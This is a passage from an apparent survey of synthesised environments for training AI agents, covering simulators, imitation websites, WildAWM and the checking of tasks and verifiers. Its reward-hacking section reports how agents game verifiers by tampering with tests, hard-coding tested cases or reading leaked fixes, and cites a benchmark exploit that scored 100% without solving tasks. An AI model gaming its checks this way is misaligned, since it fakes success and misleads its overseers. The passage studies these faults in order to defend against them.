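| Qwen3-8B, AppWorld | 20.2% | 53.4% | 56.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, AppWorld | 25.2% | 58.7% | 74.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, OfficeBench, two apps | 63.2% | 58.4% | 78.2% |

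(The AppWorld scores are for the smaller test set.)

On AppWorld, much of the benefit seems to come from training on examples of a strong agent planning and calling tools, which remain useful even when the simulator is inconsistent. The OfficeBench row shows that inconsistency can also do harm. These results are for SFT, after a judge had removed many bad trajectories. In RL, an agent could learn to exploit the inconsistencies.

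Describing an app cost $0.09, while a programmed environment cost an average of $1.02 in a small EnvScaler batch. But the programmed environment can then answer any number of calls without a model. A SimSAT trajectory costs $0.30 to generate and $0.24 to judge, which comes to roughly $0.90 per trajectory kept if failed attempts cost as much as successful ones. The successful trajectories that Lee and colleagues sampled averaged 27 tool calls, so eight attempts at one task, as in GRPO, would need more than 200 simulated replies. In one of the two runs, about 11% of attempts ended because the simulator ran out of time or couldn't produce a reply that passed the checks.

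### How far simulations stray

A judge model found 96.0% of SimSAT's replies valid in a sample of 26,716. It found 88.7% valid for 469 lookups whose answer depended on an earlier change, such as the status of the kettle order after it was cancelled. With a 4% error rate, only about a third of 27-call trajectories would have no errors if errors were independent (0.96²⁷ ≈ 0.33). The true share is probably higher because errors tend to cluster, but the sample includes only trajectories that had already passed the filters.

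A stricter test is to let an agent complete a task inside the simulation and then replay the same actions in the original environment. If the simulation was accurate, the actions should work there too. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this in *From Word to World* with a 7-billion-parameter simulator they had fine-tuned on 40,000 to 70,000 recorded trajectories per environment. Long and colleagues compared their own system, Trace2Env, with a general-purpose model prompted with a description of the world. ALFWorld is a text game about household chores, and SciWorld is one about science experiments.

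| Simulator | Environment | Success in the original | Success in the simulation | Success when replayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | ALFWorld | 61.5% | 58.2% | 59.2% |
| Fine-tuned | SciWorld | 45.4% | 42.1% | 41.1% |
| Fine-tuned | WebShop | 30.2% | 21.8% | 20.1% |
| Prompted | ALFWorld | 93% | 97% | 3% |
| Prompted | SciWorld | 85% | 92.5% | 45% |
| Trace2Env | ALFWorld | 93% | 88% | 85% |
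| Trace2Env | SciWorld | 85% | 87.5% | 60% |

(The fine-tuned rows are averages over seven agents, so compare them with the others only loosely.)

The prompted simulator's 97% in ALFWorld was almost entirely illusory. In one case, the agent typed "put", a command the game doesn't have. The simulator accepted it and kept its later responses consistent with that mistake, so the agent completed the task only in the simulation. Similarly, a simulator of the shop might let the agent cancel the delivered lamp and then correctly record the cancellation. A good memory wouldn't prevent this error, because the simulator lacks the rule that delivered items can't be cancelled.

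Fine-tuning largely fixed the simulations of the two games, which have few objects and set rules. It helped less with WebShop, where the simulator must also invent search results. Fine-tuning also requires tens of thousands of recordings from the original environment, so someone must already have access to it.

### Giving the simulator a stored state

One remedy is to keep the state outside the language model. Wang and colleagues replace the model entirely with a database and programmed tools. Trace2Env keeps the model but stores the information it needs separately. It first turns recorded trajectories (40 for ALFWorld) into a "worldbook" of commands, rules and examples. During an attempt, it also maintains a record of the environment's current state.

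In the shop example, the simulator would look up how cancellations work, then propose a reply and a list of changes, such as setting the kettle order to "cancelled". A program checks the changes against the known rules before saving them, and the next step starts from the saved record. Anything missing from the record counts as unknown, so the simulator can still invent a second address for Ana if the agent requests one.

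Long and colleagues also tested single replies in seven other environments, scoring how closely they matched the real environments' replies. With GPT-5.6 as the simulator, plain prompting scored 69.5 out of 100. Adding only the stored record and its checks raised the score to 70.8, adding only the worldbook raised it to 74.4, and the whole system scored 75.9. The worldbook's rules therefore helped more than the stored record, though a test of single replies is unlikely to show much of a record's benefit.

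Storing the state helps only if the model updates it correctly. Liu and colleagues gave seven leading models the full state and the tool's code, and asked them to predict the reply to a call and every resulting change to the state. The models were right at least 99% of the time when a call changed nothing, but got the new state exactly right in only 10% to 23% of cases when it changed something. Accuracy was 36% to 72% for a single change, and no model exceeded 4% for five. Cancelling an order could easily involve several changes, including its status, the refund and the stock count.

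For four of the models, 50% to 64% of the wrong states on calls that required three or more changes came with a reply that matched the real one exactly. An agent would read "order cancelled" with no sign that the refund was missing. The test is harsh because it counts a wrong timestamp as a failure and the models answered without extended reasoning. Anyone with the tool's code could run it instead, so simulation makes most sense where no such code exists.

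### Simulated training compared with the real thing

Despite these errors, training in a simulated environment has sometimes matched or beaten training in the original environment. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (Qwen Team, 2026) reports one of the strongest results, with a simulator trained on more than 10 million recorded trajectories. In the table, "original environment" means a live search engine in the last row and the test's own software in the others.

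| RL experiment | Test | Trained in simulation | Trained in the original environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simia | OfficeBench, two apps | 64.7% | 60.8% |
| Simia | OfficeBench, three apps | 34.5% | 28.6% |
| DreamGym | WebShop | 63.8% | 64.4% |
| DreamGym | ALFWorld | 66.5% | 72.0% |
| DreamGym | WebArena-Lite | 11.7% | 6.5% |
| Qwen-AgentWorld | WideSearch, a web research test | 50.3% | 45.6% |

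(The DreamGym figures are averages over three models trained with GRPO.)

None of these comparisons held both data and computing power equal. Simia's two runs began from the same model, but the simulated one needed an o4-mini call at every step, and o4-mini also assigned the scores. Its replies were also more helpful than OfficeBench's fixed error messages, and might explain, for example, that a meeting clashes with a lunch break. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, suggests that such feedback is more consistent and easier to explore. Lee and colleagues tested on only 72 OfficeBench tasks, so gaps of four to six points may be partly chance.

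Li, Inan and colleagues compared SFT on equal numbers of trajectories from simulated and executable environments. The simulated trajectories worked about as well on OfficeBench and on AgentBench, a mixed set of agent tests, and better on τ²-Bench. However, GPT-5 and o4-mini wrote the simulated trajectories, which may account for some of the advantage.

DreamGym's agents took no steps in the original environments, while the agents they were compared with took 80,000. But the simulator had learned from recordings of those environments, and DreamGym's agents were also given new tasks. Without new tasks, DreamGym's WebArena-Lite score fell from 13.3% to 7.3% in one trial, about the level of ordinary RL on the real sites. The paper's text reports a success rate above 30% on WebArena-Lite, but its results table shows 9% to 15%. The more practical finding is that simulated training prepares agents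 well for training in the real environments. After simulated training, 5,000 real steps brought the average to 72.5% on WebShop and 74.4% on ALFWorld, better than 80,000 real steps from scratch.

In the Qwen Team's experiment, two agents started from the same model and trained for 60 steps, one with simulated search and the other with live search. The simulator generated fictional worlds, each built around a database of 300 to 500 facts, so the agent couldn't answer from memory. It was also instructed to leave the full answer out of its search summaries. The agent trained with simulated search learned to open more pages, going from 2.5 per attempt to about 4.0, while the agent trained with live search dropped to 1.5. A developer could also shorten the summaries from a real search engine, so some of this advantage comes from controlling the search results rather than from simulation.

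That control was essential in the team's experiments with business tools. Ordinary simulated RL slightly lowered the model's score on Tool Decathlon, a test covering 32 applications, from 32.4% to 31.5%. When the simulator was also instructed to return errors and incomplete results at chosen moments, the score rose to 36.1%, and the score on MCP-Mark rose from 21.5% to 33.8%. The quality of the simulator also mattered. Training in 4,000 simulated workspaces for a general-purpose assistant raised the score on QwenClawBench from 47.9% to 55.0% with the specialised simulator, but left it at 47.8% when a general-purpose Qwen model simulated the workspaces.

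## Synthesised websites and personal computers

The environments in the last three sections return text to the agent. Many agents instead use a computer as people do, by looking at a screenshot and then clicking, typing or scrolling, so their environments need a screen as well as a state.

### Why screens are harder to synthesise

In the programmed shop, cancelling the kettle order takes a function of about ten lines. A website also needs a page that lists the order, a cancel button where people would look for one, and a way back to the other orders. The photos have to match the products, because an agent asked for "the white one" may have only the photos to identify it by. After the cancellation, the order page, the account page and the confirmation in Ana's inbox all have to be consistent.

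Imitation web applications take much more code than tool environments. Those that agents wrote for *CUA-Gym* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) average 6,127 lines, while EnvScaler's tool environments average 662. Keeping a site's pages consistent is also a problem. *InfiniteWeb* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that language models write single pages well, but that pages written separately often use different data formats or expect different functions from the same site.

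Developers who need only tools can avoid building screens. *LegoEnv* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) turned the code of 467 open-source repositories into 384 usable applications with tools but no screens. It then used 223 of those applications to build 5,465 environments, counting each task as a separate environment.

Live websites already have screens but cannot be reset, as Microsoft's *Echoverse TechReport 2* (2026) points out. Developers have therefore written new sites from a specification, imitated particular products, or installed existing software and wrapped it for agents to use.

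### Writing a site from a specification

InfiniteWeb starts from pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. A model describes each page in a phrase, such as "online bookstore website", and takes its colours, fonts and spacing from a screenshot. The model then writes eight to ten tasks before writing any code. It derives one set of records and functions from the tasks, and every page has to use that set, so the shopping cart and the order history, for example, read the same order record.

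Next, the pipeline writes the code and its tests from the same product data. If the catalogue has two items under $50, a test checks that a search for items under $50 finds exactly those two. Failures go back to the model for up to eight rounds, after which 1.5% of sites still have faults. The tests cover only what the tasks need, so an agent that strays from the expected path may find buttons that don't work.

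The verifier reads the browser's own storage, which holds the site's data and markers of the agent's progress. For a task about subscribing to a restaurant's newsletter, it gives 0.35 for submitting the form correctly, 0.30 for a matching record and 0.35 for the final confirmation. This partial credit makes many more tasks usable in GRPO because attempts at the same task more often receive different scores. In a trial with 4,000 tasks and four attempts at each, scores differed between attempts on 767 tasks with partial credit and on 174 without it. Human reviewers approved 95 of 100 sampled tasks and their verifiers.

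Zhang and colleagues trained UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a small model for controlling screens, on 600 of these tasks. They compared the result with training on 600 tasks from sites that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, wrote with the same underlying model, GPT-5:

| Test | Before training | Claude Code's sites | InfiniteWeb's sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online-Mind2Web (live websites) | 23.0% | 23.7% | 28.7% |
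| OSWorld (real desktop programs) | 24.5% | 25.2% | 31.4% |
| MobileWorld (phone apps) | 6.4% | 5.1% | 10.3% |

The number of tasks was equal, so the way the sites were written seems to matter a lot. Claude Code's sites averaged 4.9 pages, compared with 12.6 for InfiniteWeb's, and were less consistent from page to page.

*AutoWebWorld* specifies each site as a finite-state machine, which lists every state the site can be in and every action that leads from one state to another. A program can then search the list for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal and check each step. This method produced 11,663 verified trajectories from 29 sites, at $0.04 per trajectory.

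### Imitating a product

A site written from a phrase doesn't copy any product that an agent will later use. To get closer to real products, *WebArena-Infinity* (Zhou, 2026) used coding agents and browser agents to turn material such as user manuals into working web applications. Agents succeed less often on its 1,260 tasks, which span 10 environments, than on hand-built suites. This may be because the tasks are more complex, but faulty tasks would also lower the scores.

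CUA-Gym imitates 94 web applications, including Gmail, Slack, Salesforce and Shopify's store management pages. One agent researches the product, collects screenshots and writes a specification. A second agent programs the copy. A third clicks every clickable element and reports differences from the specification, which the second agent then fixes.

Each copy accepts commands to load a state, reset, and list what has changed. The same mail program can therefore open with an empty inbox in one task and a large backlog in another. Attempts run in separate sessions, so several agents can use one copy at once without seeing each other's changes.

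To make each task, one agent prepared a starting state and a correctly finished state. A second agent wrote the verifier without seeing the first agent's scripts, and the verifier had to score the starting state 0 and the finished state 1. A vote among several models then rejected about 3,100 tasks, and trial attempts by Claude Sonnet 4.6 removed another 1,278. This left 32,112 tasks, or 88% of those that reached the vote.

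The copies keep each product's layout, menus and main features but omit logins, network delays, rate limits and rare server failures. Where the real product would take a payment, the copy returns a fixed response. Legal precautions reduce the resemblance further. For public release, Wang, Lu and colleagues rename the copy of Slack "team-chat-mock", leave out logos, write their own text and replace distinctive brand colours with neutral ones. Copies of financial, medical and government sites get an extra human review, and the team will withhold any copy of a product that forbids even functional copies.

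SFT followed by RL raised a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model's score from 40.8% to 44.5% on WebArena, whose sites were not in the training data, and a 397-billion-parameter model's score from 54.0% to 56.0%. On OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of OSWorld, the two models gained 7.6 and 10.4 points. These larger gains are weaker evidence that the imitation websites help, because CUA-Gym also trains agents in 16 real desktop programs, including the LibreOffice spreadsheet program that OSWorld uses.

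A developer who owns the copy can also change it to suit the agent. Microsoft builds narrow environments around the interaction that a model keeps getting wrong. *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning* clones websites so that programs can score the agent's attempts, which avoids unsafe exploration of live sites and the biases of a language-model judge.

### Wrapping existing software

Gym-Anything (Aggarwal, Neubig and Welleck, 2026) builds environments from existing software instead of writing new applications. A coding agent writes scripts to install a program, downloads real data for it, configures it and gathers evidence that the setup worked. A separate agent then audits the evidence. Wang, Lu and colleagues count 193 environments and 7,277 tasks in the collection.

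A wrapped program has genuine menus, file formats and error messages, but checking the agent's work can be awkward. A copy built for training can report its whole state, while developers who wrap an existing program can use only what it exposes. Gym-Anything uses a vision-language model, which reads images as well as text, as its verifier. CUA-Gym's verifiers inspect the saved files instead, which has its own difficulties. For example, a common Python library for reading spreadsheets returns a cell's formula rather than its result unless the verifier is set to read the stored value, and that value exists only if a spreadsheet program has opened the file before.

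The table compares the three routes. The entries on access and on resetting wrapped software are partly inferences from how the systems work.

| | Write from a specification | Imitate a product | Wrap existing software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realism | Plausible pages, but only the functions that tasks need are tested | Familiar layout and features, without logins, payments or network faults | Genuine behaviour; realism of the data depends on the files loaded |
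| Licence and access | Needs only a description and a screenshot | Trademarks and terms of service limit what developers can release | Developers must be able to install and run the program legally |
| Reset | Rewrite the browser's storage | One command per session | Restore the program's files or a saved copy of the whole machine |
| Adding an application | About $1.93 and 20 minutes in InfiniteWeb | Research, several thousand lines of new code and click-by-click testing | Installation, configuration and suitable data, with no application code to write |

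If Ana's shop runs on open-source software, developers can install that software and fill it with data, as WebArena did by hand. If the shop runs on a service whose server code is private, they have to build an imitation of the service. Larger projects combine both approaches. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) uses synthetic applications, whose state developers can set and reset, alongside real creative, scientific and engineering programs.

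### WildAWM: a computer with a history

Most of the environments above contain one application with just enough data for a task, whereas a person's computer holds months of connected activity. *Agent World Model in the Wild* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces WildAWM, a pipeline that builds environments that are whole personal computers. WildAWM has the same first author as Agent World Model, the pipeline that generated a thousand databases. The agent can use websites in a browser, call tools and type commands, and every task requires all three.

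The open model GLM-5.2 first generates 36 fictional people, each with a job, named contacts and several continuing storylines. One is Lars Petersen, an audio-visual technician in Minneapolis who is installing a wall of displays in a sports bar. The model plans his life one day at a time, reading the state of his computer before each new day. On day 0 he files a return request for a faulty surge protector, on day 1 he orders the displays, and on day 16 he switches the wall on.

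A coding agent turns each plan into a program that adds the day's records to the websites, tool services and local files. Dates and record numbers are fixed, so running the program again on the previous day's state gives the same result. The pipeline keeps a day only if two runs match exactly, Lars can log in to his accounts, the services load, and another agent finds that the result fits the plan. Replaying the programs also resets the environment exactly.

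The coding agent uses 83 reusable recipes to keep the applications consistent. The recipe for booking a flight, for example, writes to the flight website, the email account, the direct messages, the calendar and a notes file, with the same confirmation number in each. The pipeline produced 640 saved states, one for each person and day, with eight tool services shared between them. The median state would fill 52,400 tokens of text, compared with 1,100 for the states that CUA-Gym loads.

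WildAWM's 15 websites, including Amazon, Booking and GitHub, are copies from a separate project called WebHarbor, which supplied working pages, product catalogues and photographs. Adding a sixteenth site would mean copying or writing another one. WildAWM synthesises a personal history on top of these copies. Each day adds an average of 31 kilobytes to a computer, so even after 18 days the additions make up only about 1% of the average final state of 59 megabytes.

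### Six attempts and five gates

In one of Lars's tasks, the agent confirms in a chat that the bar's owner has approved a purchase, then writes a script that combines an inventory, a parts list and a PDF to rank surge protectors. Two products on the Amazon copy have identical specifications, so the agent has to use the photos to pick the one with a white body and a digital display. It adds that one to the cart, writes a note and messages Lars's assistant.

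The verifier compares the computer before and after the attempt:

*V* = ∏ᵢ *v*ᵢ(*W*₀, *W*, *a*)

*W*₀ is the starting state, *W* is the final state, and *a* is the agent's final answer. Each check *v*ᵢ returns 1 or 0, so one failed check makes the product 0.

Each candidate task gets six attempts, three of them with a hint. The agents come from a pool of 18 combinations of three open models with six agent programs. The candidate then has to pass five gates:

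1. **Judge consistency.** The verifier, a language model that reads the evidence and an agent that inspects the computer must reach the same verdict on all six attempts.
2. **Initial unsatisfaction.** The verifier must fail the computer in its starting state, so that an agent can't pass by doing nothing.
3. **Solvability.** At least one attempt must succeed, and successful attempts must use the browser, the tools and the command line.
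4. **Difficulty.** If all three attempts without a hint succeed, the task is too easy. Two successes make it "medium", and one or none makes it "hard".
5. **Counterfactual probe.** The pipeline tells the inspecting agent that an independent audit reached the opposite verdict. The agent has to look again and keep its original verdict. This tests whether the judgement rests on evidence, since language models often give way when someone contradicts them.

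A task that fails a gate goes back to GLM-5.2 for repair, along with evidence of the failure. About 53% of candidates were eventually accepted, and only 246 of the 640 saved states got a task. The final collection has 341 tasks, 273 of them hard. More than half belong to the first six people, whom the team had used to develop the pipeline. Generating each task took an average of 70 million input tokens.

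To measure what each gate contributes, Wang, Wu and colleagues generated training data without that gate and used the data for supervised fine-tuning of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. The outside tests are Online-Mind2Web, OSWorld-Verified and QwenClawBench, which covers general-purpose assistants.

| Gate removed | Repairs per task at this gate | Average on three outside tests | WildAWM's own test tasks |
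|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 35.3% | 21.6% |
| Judge consistency | 1.09 | 28.8% | 3.8% |
| Initial unsatisfaction | 0.05 | 31.1% | 3.1% |
| Solvability | 1.16 | 33.7% | 15.9% |
| Difficulty | 0.39 | 32.6% | 7.6% |
| Counterfactual probe | 0.18 | 32.7% | 13.6% |
| (Untrained model) | – | 29.5% | 0.4% |

Judge consistency has the clearest support, because without it training did not help on the outside tests. The other results are less certain, partly because the largest drops are on WildAWM's own tasks, which had passed all five gates and so resemble the fully filtered training data. On OSWorld-Verified alone, the model trained without the probe did best, at 24.1% against 17.2% with every gate in place. Removing the initial-unsatisfaction gate also did surprisingly large damage, given that the gate led to only one repair per 20 tasks. Chance differences between the separately generated sets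 may explain some of this.

The verifiers agreed with the majority of three model judges on 95 of 100 randomly chosen attempts. Given the sample size, the true rate could plausibly be from 89% to 98%. No people took part, and one of the judges, GLM-5.2, had written the verifiers, so the judges could share some of its mistakes. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which did not help write the verifiers, each agreed with them 92% of the time.

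GPT-6 Astra solved about 60% of the 33 held-out test tasks on a single attempt, although the paper's abstract applies this figure to all 341 tasks. It failed nine of the 33 in all eight attempts. Other agents have solved every task at least once, so these nine are solvable.

### What training in WildAWM achieved

The other 308 tasks went into training, 100 for SFT and 208 for RL. SFT came first because the larger of the two Qwen models solved only 5.7% of the test tasks and the smaller one 0.4%, so most groups of RL attempts would have scored the same. In RL, each attempt scored

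*r* = min{1, *V* + (0.1/*N*) · Σᵢ *v*ᵢ}

where *N* is the number of checks. An attempt that passes three checks out of four earns 0.075, enough to rank it above a complete failure but far below a success. An attempt that breaks the format, for example with an unreadable tool call, scores −1.

Both models improved on all eight outside tests:

| Test | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.6-35B |
|---|---|---|
| Online-Mind2Web | 26.4% → 45.7% | 69.6% → 80.8% |
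| WebArena (226 tasks) | 30.1% → 39.8% | 53.5% → 67.3% |
| QwenClawBench | 44.1% → 48.4% | 57.9% → 61.4% |
| ClawEval (professional workflows) | 26.7% → 36.7% | 38.0% → 54.7% |
| CUA-Gym (200 tasks) | 21.4% → 37.4% | 53.7% → 66.0% |
| OSWorld-Verified (99 tasks) | 18.2% → 22.5% | 33.2% → 49.2% |
| OSWorld 2.0 (longer desktop tasks) | 0.9% → 1.0% | 13.2% → 21.7% |
| Agents' Last Exam (99 tasks) | 7.0% → 9.0% | 23.6% → 26.3% |
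| Average | 21.8% → 30.0% | 42.8% → 53.4% |

This is a broad improvement from only 308 tasks, although performance on the hardest quarter of the outside tasks hardly improved. Much of the improvement came from imitating GLM-5.2. On seven of the tests, SFT alone gave the larger model a net gain of 93 solved tasks, and adding RL brought the gain to 129. The environments also help without a teacher, since RL alone raised the larger model's average to 48.1%.

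Some of the improvement may come from the models learning to use the test set-up. All the models worked through OpenCode, a program designed for coding agents, with browser and desktop tools added. Before this training, the 35-billion-parameter model scored 33.2% on OSWorld-Verified in this set-up, while a slightly older Qwen model of the same size scored 54.5% in CUA-Gym's set-up, which uses only the screen. The gap is large, although the two teams used different selections of tasks.

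Training also reduced the larger model's use of graphical tools from 16.3% of its tool calls to 1.6%, even though GLM-5.2 used them for 13.6% of its calls. The trained model could still reach websites through a browser that it controlled from the command line. The gains are therefore good evidence that WildAWM teaches an agent to complete long tasks across several applications, but much weaker evidence that it teaches the agent to use a graphical interface.

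## How tasks and verifiers are checked

Before training on any task, careful developers check whether an agent can complete it and whether the verifier can distinguish good attempts from bad ones. WildAWM's five gates are an elaborate version of these checks. They matter most in training, because the model learns to do whatever the verifier rewards.

### False acceptance and false rejection

A verifier can accept a failed attempt, as EnvScaler's checklist would if it missed a needless cancellation of the lamp order. It can also reject a correct attempt, as an exact comparison of databases might if a note were worded differently.

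On a hard task, even low error rates can spoil the rewards. Let *p* be the share of attempts that are truly correct, *a* the probability that the verifier accepts an incorrect attempt, and *b* the probability that it rejects a correct one. Of all attempts, a share *p*(1 − *b*) is correct and rewarded, and a share (1 − *p*)*a* is incorrect and rewarded. The share of rewarded attempts that are correct is therefore

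*C* = *p*(1 − *b*) / [*p*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *p*)*a*]

Suppose a weak agent makes 1,000 attempts at the cancellation and gets 5% of them right. The verifier wrongly accepts 5% of the failures and wrongly rejects 20% of the successes. It therefore rewards 40 of the 50 correct attempts and about 47.5 of the 950 incorrect ones. Only about 46% of the rewarded attempts are correct, even though the verifier classifies 94% of all attempts correctly.

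| Truly correct attempts | False acceptance | False rejection | Correct share of rewarded attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 20% | 46% |
| 5% | 5% | 0% | 51% |
| 5% | 1% | 20% | 81% |
| 50% | 5% | 20% | 94% |

A verifier that sometimes accepts failed attempts is most harmful on hard tasks, because failures far outnumber successes. It is much less of a problem for an agent that succeeds half the time.

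If developers use the verifier to choose trajectories for SFT, *C* is the share of good examples in the training data. RL is more tolerant because it compares attempts with one another. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, give the average reward as

E[*r* | *c*] = *a* + (1 − *a* − *b*) · *c*

where *c* is 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for an incorrect one. In the example, correct attempts earn 0.80 on average and incorrect ones 0.05. GRPO subtracts the group's average score, which removes the constant *a* and leaves the true signal multiplied by *J* = 1 − *a* − *b*, here 0.75. The model should still learn the right thing, only more slowly. If *J* is zero, the scores carry no information, and if it is negative, they push the model towards worse attempts.

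This assumes that the errors are random. Experiments with artificial random errors mostly fit the prediction. In one that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of mathematics questions, and a Qwen model's score on a standard test still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%. With correct rewards, it reached 75.9%. A Llama model, however, collapsed when they reversed only 30%.

### Doing nothing must fail, and a known solution must pass

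Two simple tests catch many faults without human or model judgement. Developers run the verifier on the untouched starting state, which must fail, and then on the result of a known solution, which must pass. For Ana's task, the verifier should fail the database while the kettle order is still pending and pass it after a script cancels the order and refunds her card. For a mined coding task, the known solution is the gold patch.

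The no-action test would have caught the τ-bench tasks that an empty response could pass. When the agent should refuse a request, the verifier also has to check what the agent tells the customer.

Synthesised tasks have no project history to supply a gold patch. In SynthAPI, Szot and colleagues use a solver program instead. A language model writes the instruction, the verifier and the starting database, and then a program that completes the task with the agent's own tools. Unlike the agent, the solver has full access to the database, so it can use Ana's order number without searching for it. The pipeline keeps the task only if

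*V*(*D*₀) = 0 and *V*(*D*_solver) = 1

where *V* is the verifier's verdict, *D*₀ the untouched database and *D*_solver the database after the solver has run.

Full access makes a working solver easier to write but weakens the test, because the solver can succeed at a task that is impossible for the agent, such as one where the agent's tools offer no way to find the order number. One model also writes the instruction, verifier and solver, so all three may share the same misreading of the task.

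When a task has no known solution, developers can only wait for an agent to succeed, and repeated failure is hard to interpret. One founder told Barber and Denain that a task no agent has solved may be infeasible unless a second person has completed it without seeing the answer.

### Prime Intellect's validation

Prime Intellect's *Scaling Agentic RL* (July 2026) describes how the company put 23 public collections, with about 365,000 tasks in total, behind one interface. The company ran the no-action and gold-patch tests on several of the coding collections, each time in a fresh container and with the collection's own scoring method. It retried failed gold patches up to ten times to separate tasks that never work from those that work intermittently. Further independent runs caught more of the intermittent tasks. The company published the excluded tasks along with the cleaned collections.

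| Collection | Tasks before | Tasks after | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2E-Gym | 4,578 | 4,522 | 99% |
| SWE-Lego | 4,432 | 4,323 | 98% |
| Scale-SWE | 20,181 | 17,202 | 85% |
| Multi-SWE | 4,703 | 2,232 | 47% |
| SWE-rebench V2 | 32,079 | 6,275 | 20% |

Most of R2E-Gym's 56 losses came from tests that depended on the network or on timing. In Multi-SWE, which covers seven programming languages, the no-action test found tasks that counted as solved before anyone had changed the code. Other common faults were containers that no longer worked and expected outputs that had changed over time.

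The table doesn't rank the collections by quality. For SWE-rebench V2, Prime Intellect dropped entire languages whose containers were broken, which may have removed some sound tasks too. The procedures also differed. An R2E-Gym task could pass on any of several tries, while tasks from Multi-SWE and SWE-rebench V2 had to pass two separate gold-patch runs. Some failures may also come from moving the tasks to another company's machines, since SWE-rebench V2's own pipeline had already run every task before and after its fix.

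### Tests that demand one implementation

A gold patch always passes tests written for it, so running it can't show whether those tests would reject a different correct fix. OpenAI's audits found many tests in SWE-bench Verified that reject correct fixes, and the problem is at least as common in training data.

In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) audited SWE-Gym, the collection of about 2,400 tasks mentioned earlier. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol examined every condition that a fix had to meet to pass the tests. When either model flagged a condition as possibly unfair, coding agents wrote an alternative fix that followed the issue but differed on that point, and ran the tests on it. The audit counted an error only if the fix failed the tests and the models considered it reasonable. Of the 2,001 tasks judged this way, 55% had at least one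 such error. About half of these involved behaviour that was not requested in the issue.

The errors were concentrated in the tasks that looked hardest. In a training sample, 74% of the tasks that a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model never solved in eight attempts had unfair tests, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. A task that the model never solves is therefore more likely to be faulty than merely hard. Some faulty tasks were easy to repair. In one case, adding a sentence to the issue raised the model's successes from zero to seven out of eight.

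Developers often discard tasks that the model never solves, but this does little to fix the problem because the model learns almost nothing from those tasks under GRPO anyway. The errors that affect training are in tasks that the model sometimes solves, and these faulty tasks supplied about a fifth of the groups with differing scores. In one task from the data library pandas, which resembles the scikit-learn example from SWE-bench, a hidden test requires the pandas developers' exact wording of a warning. All eight attempts in one group added a warning. The two that reproduced the original sentence passed, and four others failed only because of their wording. GRPO therefore rewarded the model for reproducing a sentence it may have remembered from the real project.

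Zhang, Xu and colleagues measured the effect by training the same model on different sets of 512 tasks, with three runs per set. The original and audited sets were equally difficult.

| Training tasks | SWE-bench Verified (397 tasks) | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 57.2% | 53.8% |
| Original | 60.2% | 53.5% |
| Original, with never-solved tasks replaced | 61.3% | 51.4% |
| Audited | 62.6% | 56.2% |
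| Audited, with extra tests for wrong patches | 62.6% | 57.3% |

Training on the audited tasks added 2.4 and 2.7 points on the two tests, compared with training on the original tasks. Individual runs varied by about as much, but when each run's gains were averaged over both tests, every run on audited tasks gained more than every run on the originals. Replacing the never-solved tasks gave no such benefit. Part of the gain may come from the audited set having hard tasks that can be solved, rather than from the removal of misleading rewards. The experiment couldn't separate these two effects.

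### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the work. A coding agent might write code that handles only the cases in the tests, interfere with the tests, or find the finished fix in files that its container shouldn't include. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality of an environment. One founder said it takes "many many iterations" to make a verifier robust.

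Reward hacking is more dangerous than random false acceptance because the model can learn to repeat it. Suppose one attempt in a group of eight succeeds through a trick and the other seven fail. GRPO gives that attempt a large advantage, so the model uses the trick more often and the rate of false acceptance rises. In one experiment in Gupta and Joshi's survey, researchers rigged a verifier to accept any answer to an arithmetic problem that contained the word "python", and the model's accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct verifier. When a similar fault worked only half the time, the model didn't learn to exploit it. Gupta and Joshi conclude that whether a model can find and reproduce an error matters more than how common the error is at first. Most of this evidence comes from mathematics, and they found no training studies of agents up to September 2026.

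The usual defence is to keep everything the verifier uses away from the agent. The original containers for R2E-Gym and Multi-SWE held tests or scoring scripts that the agent could read. Prime Intellect hides these files and adds them back only for scoring, and does the same with reference outputs in its other collections. The company has seen reward hacking in its own training runs, and warns that hiding files may not prevent it while attempts are scored in the agent's container, because the agent may have altered something there. It plans to score attempts in a separate container.

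This weakness has affected well-known benchmarks too. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) cites an exploit that scored 100% on SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench without solving any tasks. The benchmarks' verifiers ran in containers that the agent or its patch could modify.

Isolation doesn't help if the tests are too weak to fail a wrong patch. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, ran rewarded patches alongside the reference fixes and had language models review the differences. The models judged 6.9% of 873 patches from SWE-smith's training data to be wrong, 5.4% of 485 from R2E-Gym's, and 2.3% of 384 from a collection based on SWE-rebench V2. Zhang, Xu and colleagues found a much higher rate of 26% in SWE-Gym, but they counted any patch that broke existing behaviour, while Rajan counted only patches that went wrong on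 something the issue described. Many of these patches are probably mistakes rather than tricks, but training still rewards them.

Stronger tests may not help much if they cover only some of the tasks. Zhang, Xu and colleagues added tests that caught about a quarter of the wrong patches. A model trained with these tests passed them barely more often than one trained without them. Its scores on outside tests didn't change detectably either, though those tests also accept some wrong patches, which could have hidden an improvement.

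### Repairing 500 synthetic websites

Faults in the environment can do as much harm as faults in the verifier. If the shop's checkout button does nothing, every attempt to place an order fails and the model learns nothing useful. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) measured this on 500 synthetic websites of 15 to 30 pages each, covering shopping, banking, education, healthcare, social media and government services.

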